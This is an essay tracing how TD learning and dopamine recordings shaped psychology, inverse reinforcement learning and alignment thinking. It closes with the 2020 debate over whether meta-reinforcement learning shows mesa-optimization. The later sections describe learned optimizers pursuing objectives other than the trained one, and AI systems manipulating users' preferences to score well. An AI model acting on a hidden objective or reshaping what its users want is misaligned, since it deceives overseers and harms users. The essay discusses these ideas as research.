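For example, when a move raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning, the program can learn from it long before the game ends. If γ is 0, the learner considers only the immediate outcome, and the rule reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's except for some details of timing.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The value before the light stays close to 0 because nothing indicates that the light is coming.

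On the first trial, the light has no value, so there is no error when it comes on. The reward then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.5 because the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.5. The reward is now half expected, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the reward |
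|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After full learning, no reward | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The error moves from the reward to the light as the learner comes to expect the reward. If the reward then does not arrive, the error when the reward was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The same arithmetic explains second-order conditioning. If a sound is then played before the light, the positive prediction error when the light appears raises the value of the sound, even when no reward follows.

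TD learning also predicted an exception to blocking. An animal that has learned about one signal should still learn about an added signal if the new one starts earlier, and the old signal should then lose strength. Nobody had observed this when Sutton and Barto introduced the model. James Kehoe and two colleagues tested it in 1987 by training rabbits to close their inner eyelids, and the rabbits behaved as the model predicted. TD learning had therefore correctly predicted a new finding about animal behaviour before it succeeded in explaining dopamine.

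### The dopamine recordings

Researchers had long connected dopamine with reward. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, and later work showed that stimulating the most effective sites excites dopamine pathways. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and animals given drugs that block dopamine learn more slowly to press a bar for food. The natural conclusion was that dopamine neurons signal reward itself.

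Wolfram Schultz's laboratory first studied dopamine neurons for their role in movement. The loss of these neurons causes Parkinson's disease, which makes it hard to start moving, yet their activity seemed to have little to do with movements. In experiments published in 1990, Ranulfo Romo and Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys reached into a covered box for food. More than 80 per cent of the neurons fired when the monkey touched food, but not when it merely moved its arm or touched a bare wire. Once the monkeys had learned that the sight and sound of an opening door meant food, 77 per cent of the neurons fired when the door opened and no longer when the monkey touched the food.

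In a later task, one light showed the monkey which of two levers would give it juice, and a second light signaled when to press. The neurons responded to the second light when the delay between the lights varied from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, but not when it was always one second. This fits TD learning, because a light that arrives at an uncertain time changes the prediction of when the juice will come.

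Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, were the first to set out the dopamine theory explicitly. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalled that journals rejected the work seven times. The better-known statement came a year later from Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, who described three patterns in the monkeys' neurons:

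- Before learning, an unexpected drop of juice produced a short burst of firing.
- After learning, the burst came at the light that predicted the juice, and the juice itself had no effect.
- If the monkey made a mistake and the juice did not come, firing fell below its normal rate at the time when the juice was due.

These patterns match the first row of the table and the last two. The drop in firing came more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping track of the time. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons showed the responses they described.

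The model needs two further assumptions to produce numbers that resemble the recordings. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues added a constant background rate to the TD error. They also assumed that the brain has a separate signal for each moment since the light came on, each with its own adjustable weight. Without some way to track time, the model could not predict when the juice is due. They acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain keeps track of a signal in this way.

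### Why the match persuaded people

The older idea that dopamine signals reward could not explain why the neurons stopped responding to juice that the monkeys still wanted and drank. The Rescorla–Wagner rule could explain that, but not why the burst of firing moved to the light. TD learning explained both, and the drop in firing when the juice failed to arrive, with a single equation that already existed.

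The order of events also counts in the theory's favour, because it makes the circularity that Gigerenzer and Sturm describe less of a worry here. Romo and Schultz were studying movement, and they published their recordings years before Montague and his colleagues set out the dopamine theory. The description of the results is less independent of the theory than the recordings are. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that their description "already incorporates the idea" that the neurons encode expectations.

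Anatomy made the theory more plausible. A TD error is a single number that many parts of a learning system need at once, and the axon of one dopamine neuron can make about 500,000 connections. Scientists already suspected that dopamine helps change the strength of connections between neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa write that very few findings of this kind are so striking at first glance, and they consider the basic result one of the most replicated in neuroscience.

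But researchers can easily count this success twice. Sutton and Barto had based TD learning on experiments with animals, as Schultz and colleagues noted, so it was not an engineering method that happened to fit the brain. It is therefore not surprising that animals learn roughly as TD learning predicts. The new discovery was that particular cells carry a signal resembling the error. The brain could instead have spread the calculation over many areas or learned in some other way.

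### What the theory left out

Psychologists had known since the 1930s that animals can learn without reward. Edward Tolman showed that rats that had merely explored a maze could later use what they learned to find food. In 1939 Wilfred Brogden reported a simpler case, now called sensory preconditioning. An experimenter repeatedly presents two neutral signals together, such as a bell and a light, and later pairs only one of them with something that matters to the animal. The animal then responds to the other signal too.

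A basic TD learner cannot do this. While the bell and the light occur together, r is 0 and every value is 0, so δ is 0 and the learner changes nothing. It therefore has no record of the pairing to use when one of them later becomes important. Basic TD also fails to explain latent inhibition, in which an animal is slower to learn about a signal it has often met without consequences. A learner driven only by reward errors would treat the familiar signal as new.

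By the 1980s, blocking experiments had shown that animals may learn about a blocked signal if the outcome's sensory properties change, and not only if the outcome becomes larger or smaller. This suggested that a single reward error could not fully explain their learning, since rats apparently notice what they get as well as how good it is.

The recordings had exceptions too. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons responded as described. The neurons also fired at new sights and sounds unrelated to reward, though usually for only a few presentations. They seldom responded to signals of something unpleasant, so the theory explained little about punishment.

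The notes to the 1997 paper describe a result that only partly matched the TD model. When juice arrived half a second early, the neurons fired, as the model predicted. The model also predicted a dip in firing at the usual time, because it still predicted juice then, but no dip occurred. Schultz and colleagues nevertheless cited the experiment as one that their model could explain. Sutton and Barto later called the mismatch "one of the most troubling discrepancies".

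They listed several of the other gaps as questions for future work. One was that the signal carried no detail, so an animal that knows only that something was better than expected might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Exploring a simple theory that explained so much was reasonable in 1997. But the results on learning without reward were older than the theory, and anyone who said that dopamine explained how animals learn was leaving them out. After 2013, similar results became central to the case against the theory, while variants such as distributional RL, in which neurons learn a range of predictions instead of one average, offered an explanation for some of the differences between neurons.

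### Undoing blocking with light

Recordings cannot show whether dopamine bursts cause learning or merely accompany it. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the evidence before direct tests as "largely, if not entirely, correlative". Drugs act for too long to imitate a burst that lasts a fraction of a second. Optogenetics solved this problem. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on through an optical fibre in the brain.

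Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used the technique to revisit Kamin's discovery. If blocking happens because an expected reward produces no dopamine burst, an artificial burst at the right moment should undo it. The experiment had three stages:

1. For 14 or 15 sessions, rats heard a 30-second sound ten times a session. While it played they could earn up to six servings of sugar water by putting their heads into a port.
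2. For four days a flashing light accompanied the sound. The sugar water was the same, so the rats should have learned little about the light.
3. The next day the team presented the flashing light alone three times, without sugar water, and measured how much more time the rats spent at the port than just before it.

The analysis included 28 rats in three groups. In stage two, the team stimulated the first group's dopamine neurons with 20 pulses of light over one second with each serving of sugar water. The second group received the same stimulation, but between trials. The third group received the pulses with the sugar water but lacked the gene that would have made their neurons respond to light.

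On the first test trial, rats in the first group spent more time at the port than rats in either of the other groups. The stimulation had made them learn about a signal they would otherwise have ignored. Stimulation between trials had no such effect, so its timing mattered.

The result is less solid than its reputation suggests. The difference between the groups was clear on the first test trial, but averaged over all three trials it fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). An earlier experiment without stimulation had confirmed that the team's procedure produces blocking, but there the difference was clear over three trials (p = 0.003) and not on the first (p = 0.095). But the stimulation experiment repeated a pilot study, and a second kind of test supported the same conclusion.

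In that test, the team trained rats to expect sugar water, then gave them plain water or nothing. Rats normally lose interest when this happens. Rats that received three seconds of stimulation when the sugar water was due also lost some interest, but they kept returning to the port more than the controls did. Some of that difference remained the next day, when there was no stimulation.

Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water more attractive. They gave rats two flavours and stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which counts against this explanation.

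The possibility that the stimulation acted as a second reward is harder to rule out, because rats will work to receive it. Steinberg and colleagues argued that the rats would then have needed separate prediction errors for sugar water and stimulation, which fits poorly with blocking. But a TD learner could also treat the stimulation as an increase in the reward, r. This would raise the prediction error, and the rats would learn about the light just as they would if the burst were the error itself.

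Sutton and Barto think that experiments of this kind show convincingly that bursts of dopamine act as a teaching signal, but not that the signal is specifically a TD error. Because the experimenter creates the burst, the experiments can show how it affects the rest of the brain but not how the brain would have calculated its size. Later experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* even found that cues paired with stimulation became linked to the events that followed without gaining value of their own.

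### From a match to an argument for reinforcement learning

The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook appeared in 1998, a year after the *Science* paper on dopamine. The second edition, published in 2018, added long chapters on psychology and neuroscience. The neuroscience chapter works through a simplified version of the monkey experiments and derives each of the main patterns of dopamine activity from the TD error. Sutton and Barto call the theory "remarkably resilient" to new results.

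They also use TD learning to explain what conditioning is for. On their account, an animal's nervous system is trying to make accurate long-term predictions, within the limits of how it represents the world. This is a larger claim than that some neurons behave like δ, because it gives the animal's learning the same purpose as the algorithm. The rabbit experiment supports it. Latent learning fits it only if the predictions can concern things other than reward, which the textbook allows but the 1997 dopamine theory did not.

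The textbook is more cautious about the reward itself. In the equation, r is a single number that comes from outside the learner. Sutton and Barto think it unlikely that a brain contains one master reward signal, and they treat r as a summary of many signals from many systems. The dopamine recordings therefore do not show that an animal has a single reward it is built to maximise. This matters because writers on alignment later relied on those recordings.

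In March 2025 Sutton and Barto received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. ACM (2025), the professional society that gives the award, said that observations from psychology motivated their early work and that reinforcement learning was "partly inspired by neuroscience". It also said that algorithms developed in AI now "provide the best explanations for a wide range of findings" about dopamine in the human brain. The experiments that established the theory used monkeys, and the causal test used rats. Later studies of people also found signals resembling prediction errors.

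Sutton has called the parallel with dopamine the biggest interaction ever between engineering and biology. The magazine article that quotes him treats the parallel as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for structure in data. It says that "neither is how living brains learn". But Sutton and Barto classify the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the ancestor of TD learning, as a supervised rule, and Brogden's animals learned without any reward that two signals go together, which is much closer to unsupervised learning.

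The evidence that reinforcement learning works in machines does not depend on whether dopamine neurons compute δ. Programs trained with TD learning played backgammon at master level in the 1990s, and AlphaGo, which also used reinforcement learning, beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017.

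## Inferring goals from behaviour, in psychology and in AI, since 1998

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward from the behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. He hoped that it would help to model human and animal behaviour, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wrote that a machine could use them to learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could use them to find the reward "being optimized by a natural system".

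The natural systems Ng and Russell discussed included foraging bees. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had modelled bees with a fourth author in 1995, a year before the three set out the dopamine theory. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore took some of its motivation from the same research programme. But this early work treats animals only as a possible application, and asking which reward a bee optimises assumes that it optimises one.

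Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, for example, all actions are equally good, so that reward fits any behaviour. Early algorithms chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They assumed that the behaviour was the best possible, but people make mistakes, so later researchers mostly switched to a rule that allows for error.

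### The noisy-choice rule

The rule makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of option a, usually the future reward the person can expect from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose two options have values of 2 and 1. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. At β = 1 the chance of choosing the better option is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent, and at β = 3 it is 95 per cent.

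An observer who sees only the choices can work out the product of β and the difference in value, but not either one separately. A split of 73 to 27 means that the product is 1. The person could have a β of 1 and be choosing between options that differ in value by 1, or could be choosing more carefully, with a β of 3, between options that differ by only a third.

The rule comes from psychology. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a strength and that people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. If the strength is exp(βQ), the result is the rule above. Luce's theory implies that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, which is not always plausible. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and catches a red bus the other half. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule treats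 it as a new option and predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time.

AI researchers call the rule Boltzmann rationality, because the same formula appears in statistical physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how they extended it from actions to direct comparisons, which are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people say which of two answers from a language model they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

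P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the noisy-choice rule for two options with β set to 1, so scores of 2 and 1 again give 73 per cent. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Engineers build the rule into the reward model, so a reward model that predicts human comparisons well is not independent support for the psychologists' rule.

### Guessing where a circle is going

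Psychologists used the same mathematics to explain how people work out what others want. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented a first version of their theory at a machine-learning conference, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and the full version in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They proposed that people expect others to plan more or less rationally, and use this expectation to infer others' goals by working backwards from their actions. Citing Ng and Russell, they called this process "inverse planning" or "inverse reinforcement learning".

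The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The model finds the first term on the right by planning a route to each possible goal. Every step has a penalty that depends on its length, and the noisy-choice rule turns the penalties of the available steps into probabilities. A goal becomes more likely when the observed steps would have been a low-penalty way to reach it.

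In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a simple maze with possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the circle had to go around a solid wall to reach either A or B, and people rated the two about equally when it did. If the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the circle still went around, people thought B was less likely, so they were taking into account a path the circle could have taken but didn't.

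The second experiment asked people to judge, after seeing a longer path, what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the judgements with three versions of their model and with a simple rule of thumb, that the circle is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

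| Assumption about the circle | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading where it last moved | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the latest step was ambiguous and people relied on the earlier part of the path. The third experiment separated the theories more clearly, although two of the models, including the rule of thumb, could predict future routes only after Baker and colleagues extended them.

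No single version of the model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. Critics of Bayesian cognitive science complain about this kind of freedom to vary a model between experiments. Baker and colleagues partly answered them by showing that, in each experiment, the version that best matched people's judgements also best explained the circles' movements. An ideal observer would therefore have switched assumptions in the same way.

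The instructions are a bigger limitation. The experimenters told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments that the aliens moved towards goals. The results therefore show how people infer a goal once they believe that there is one. Studies of infants avoid this problem because infants can't be given such instructions. In work that György Gergely and colleagues began publishing in 1995, infants of 6 to 12 months expected even moving shapes to take efficient routes to a goal. Liu and Spelke (2017) still considered it an open question whether infants' earliest understanding of agents centres on this assumption. Machine learning supplied a way to make numerical predictions from the idea that people expect others to act efficiently, but it did not supply the idea itself, since the infant work began before Russell posed his problem.

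In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to infer what an agent believes and can see, again by inverting planning methods from AI.

### Seeing reward-seekers and being one

Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to theory of mind in general, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. On this account, you predict what a friend will do by running a reinforcement learning model with the beliefs and desires you think your friend has. You infer those beliefs and desires from what your friend does by running the model backwards. Jara-Ettinger counts progress on giving AI systems human values among the successes of inverse reinforcement learning.

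According to the review, the theory fits only loosely. Researchers disagree on whether the reward in the model corresponds to a goal, a desire or an intention. The usual models represent a desire as a number for each state of the world, but real desires depend on one another. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither alone. The models also assume that everyone with the same beliefs and desires chooses in the same way, although people know that some of their friends are forgetful or impatient.

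Jara-Ettinger also suggests that theory of mind may work so well because it "only approximates how humans actually make choices". The claim that people *see* others as seeking rewards is therefore separate from the claim that people *do* seek rewards, though both use the same equations. The maze experiments support the first claim. Participants watched circles that the experimenters had programmed, so their answers are not evidence of how people choose.

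Baker and colleagues compared people's understanding of each other to their intuitions about physics. Many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, although it goes straight. A psychologist's model could predict these expectations perfectly and still be wrong about how the ball moves. People's theory of each other may be similarly simplified. Baker and colleagues thought human planning might be close to rational in some settings, such as finding a way through a maze, and left the comparison with real behaviour to future research.

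### A game with a hidden reward

Alignment researchers wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, which seems to require the second claim. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two faults in the obvious plan of having a robot learn a person's reward and adopt it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself. Second, efficient behaviour is often a poor demonstration. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should show it where the spare beans are, even if they aren't needed that day.

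"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) proposes a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers, called θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to help it do so.

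In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer that staples matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that interprets this choice as teaching makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less than two staples would be, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

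Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting like a solitary expert is not always the best way to teach a robot. They also tested the idea, without human participants, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot did better when the simulated human gave instructive demonstrations than when the simulated human collected as much reward as possible.

By definition, the game has a fixed θ that the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered no psychological evidence for this. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally, but its faster method requires the human to have full information, including θ.

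### Why behaviour cannot reveal both goals and mistakes

If someone loses a game of chess, they may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this ambiguity applies to all behaviour. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and any reward can produce it when paired with a suitable planner.

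Three odd explanations fit whatever a person does:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward for each action they actually take, and is perfectly rational.
- The person gets a penalty for each action they actually take, and is perfectly *irrational*, always choosing the worst option.

For any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. In the noisy-choice rule, for example, if you reverse the signs of β and every value, the minus signs cancel and every choice keeps the same probability.

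Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. Scientists would normally choose the simplest explanation that fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the behaviour. The programs for the three odd explanations are hardly any longer than that, which puts these explanations among the simplest available. The mirror image is about as simple as the original.

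A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For instance, thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. The mirror-image problem is harder to avoid, because the mirrored explanation differs from the original by only two minus signs.

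People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and that AI systems would need some too. Inverse planning experiments are a way to find out what those assumptions are. The first claim, about how people see each other, is therefore useful for alignment even if the second is false. Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and psychologists can measure those judgements.

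### Whether there is a reward to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that alignment should aim at a person's reward or preferences. They grant that the noisy-choice rule is useful, but point out that people's errors are systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they change their minds when the same choice is worded differently. The rule's β represents only random error. If a chess player falls for the same trap in every game, a system using the rule will tend to infer that the player likes the trap.

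Programmers could add known biases to a model one by one, but might miss important ones. A system could instead learn the biases and the preferences together, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an obstacle to this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models that treat many errors as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this approach too, but thought it extremely difficult in practice and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

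A deeper objection, which better models of error would not answer, is that people often work out what they prefer from their reasons and values when they have to choose. Someone may have no settled ranking of a career against a friendship for an observer to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI assistant with standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

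Defenders of reward models can reply that engineers need only a summary that works, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the brain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Defenders of the cooperative game could add that θ can be as detailed as necessary, with different values for different circumstances, but θ would still have to stay fixed while the robot learns it.

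*Constructive Alignment* (2026) challenges that remaining assumption. It argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system can score well by changing what its users want. Measuring how well the system satisfies their stated preferences would not detect this. Armstrong and Mindermann had suggested testing for such manipulation by checking whether the AI pushes people into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward badly, but this test requires already knowing the person's reward.

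## First uses of brain models in alignment, 2015 to 2021

From 2015, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, used theories of the brain to predict how advanced AI would work and how it would come to have goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, infers a person's goals from their choices and needs no theory of how the brain produces those choices.

### A brain that learns almost everything

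An early example is *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay Jacob Cannell posted in 2015. LessWrong's founding essays had drawn heavily on evolved modularity, the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or choosing mates. Cannell argued instead that only a general learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits are innate, and that people learn the rest.

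His best evidence came from cases in which part of the cortex had come to process a different sense than usual. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see, though not as well as normal. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. Brain scans published in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in cortex that normally handles vision.

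Cannell concluded that human-level AI would probably resemble the brain, because a general learner is easier to build than a large set of specialised programs. He thought its character would depend on the data it learned from, so developers who wanted a benevolent AI should concentrate on its upbringing. He proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds, starting with worlds that had no computers, and never letting them find out that they were in a simulation. He deferred the problem of giving them good values, but expected the answer to come from studying how people acquire theirs.

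The ferret experiment is independent of machine learning, and it suggests that one piece of cortex can take over the function of another. It is much weaker evidence about values, because the surgeons changed the cortex's input from the eyes but not the animals' innate rewards. Cannell counted the reward system as innate, so even on his theory an AI's values would not depend on data alone.

Cannell's other main support was the recent success of deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn from data by simple algorithms. This part of the argument is circular, because it uses deep learning as evidence that the brain is a general learner, then uses the brain as evidence that general learners are the way to build AI. An early commenter on the essay raised a similar problem, observing that whenever an AI technique becomes popular, people announce that the brain works that way, and a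 few years later they say it works in some other way. The commenter also pointed out that the same regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, and that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damage to a region destroys whatever it has learned, and that the visual cortex may simply be the region closest to the input from the eyes.

Two years later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced many of the same readers to predictive processing. In his 2017 review of Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, he used the theory to explain why people overlook a repeated "the", why they can't tickle themselves and how placebos relieve pain. The theory appealed to him because it explains how expectations distort perception without making people lose touch with reality. He drew no conclusions about AI.

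Alexander's review linked dopamine to confidence in predictions, which he thought fitted the slow, hesitant movements of Parkinson's disease. In the theory based on TD learning, dopamine instead signals an error in predicted reward. Both accounts involve prediction, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 DeepMind model of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, led to a sharper dispute. Wang and colleagues started from a puzzle. On the standard theory, dopamine teaches an animal by changing the strength of connections between neurons. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also keep track of recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, which looks like a second complete system for learning from reward. Wang and colleagues proposed that the first system trains the second. Their computer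 model works as follows:

1. A recurrent network stands for the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it. The network's activity feeds back into it, so it can keep a memory of what has just happened. At each step it receives its current observation, its last action and its last reward.
2. The network works through thousands of related problems. In the simplest kind it chooses between two levers, each with its own chance of paying out, and the chances are new in every problem.
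3. A reward prediction error, standing for dopamine, slowly changes the network's connections. The changes are too slow to solve any single problem, but over many problems they favour connections that help with new ones.
4. The team then freezes the connections and gives the network problems it has not met before.

The frozen network still learned by trying both levers and gradually settling on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms written for the purpose. Its connections could no longer change, so it must have stored what it learned in its activity. When the team trained it on levers whose chances of reward always added up to 1, it found the better lever sooner, because a failure on the left was now evidence for the right. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning algorithm produces another that is faster and suits the problems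 at hand.

One of their six simulations repeated a 1949 experiment by Harry Harlow. He offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After six tries, with the objects in random positions each time, he replaced them with two new ones. At first the monkeys took several tries to learn which object to pick. After long practice they needed only one, staying with their first choice if it had food under it and switching if it didn't. The network saw pairs of unfamiliar images on a simulated screen, and after training it also chose correctly from the second try on. However, the published learning curve averages only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the best performance. Training can produce this kind of learner, but the other 36 networks fell short of that level.

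In another simulation, the chances of reward held steady for a while and then began to switch often. Like people, the network learned faster when the chances switched often. Its learning rate, estimated from its choices, was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train it. Wang and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the algorithm the network had learned differs from the one that trained it. But the two rates apply to different things, since the training rate governs changes to connections and the network's own rate governs changes to an estimate of value. The network's ability to adjust its rate to the circumstances is better evidence that the algorithms differ.

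### Optimizers that training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in a similar sense, because it searches for a network that performs well. If that network also carries out a search, they called it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewards.

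Suppose engineers train a program to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would score equally well. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the second program would navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and his colleagues used human beings as their main real-world example. Evolution favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It produced plants, which mostly carry out fixed responses, and people, who make plans. But people plan for things they care about, and few care how common their genes become. A couple who decide not to have children are competently pursuing goals that evolution did not select for.

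The evidence that some couples choose not to have children doesn't come from machine learning, so this example avoids the circularity in Cannell's argument. However, it is a single case, and it is relevant to AI only if evolution resembles the way engineers train AI systems.

### The 2020 dispute

Adam Scholl connected the two ideas in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 post based on the DeepMind paper and an interview with one of its authors. According to Scholl, the team first noticed the effect in its networks and then looked for it in the brain, since finding it there would suggest that the technique could handle very complex tasks. The conditions seemed easy to meet, requiring only a system with memory that was trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related problems. The result alarmed Scholl, who considered it a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization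 and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". If a network's input doesn't show which lever is better, the best strategy must depend on earlier tries, so training that rewards success will produce a network that uses its history. Shah was willing to call this a learning algorithm, but he objected that readers had treated a predictable result as important new evidence. He said the post had received more votes from Alignment Forum members than any earlier post. A moderator who had featured it later withdrew the endorsement.

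Scholl asked why experienced researchers had been surprised if the result was so predictable. Shah admitted he couldn't explain their surprise, and counted it as evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists. But researchers at OpenAI had already built a very similar system on purpose, which makes the learning look less spontaneous than the post's title suggests.

Hubinger agreed with Shah and added that the experiments were not evidence about the networks' internal structure. They show that a network learns, whereas mesa-optimization is a claim about how it chooses what to do. Another commenter pointed out that a network could solve some of these tasks with a simple rule, such as usually picking the image that had recently given the most reward. Someone else replied that such networks seem to learn something much more sophisticated, an approximation to Bayesian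 inference. Even so, a network can keep a very accurate running estimate of which lever is better without searching through plans or having an objective of its own.

Scholl also drew a more hopeful inference from the brain. If dopamine creates a second learner in everyone's head, it is notable how rarely the two learners come into disastrous conflict. One reader replied that humanity as a whole is such a disaster when judged by what evolution selects for. But that reply is about the conflict between evolution and the brain, which was Hubinger's example, while Scholl was writing about two parts of the same brain.

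### What was known about real brains

Scholl's main conclusion was about AI, and the network in the simulations was already an AI system. It would still learn with its weights frozen even if dopamine turned out to play no part in training the prefrontal cortex. The brain could also provide an example of how capable this kind of learner can become, but only if the same process happens there.

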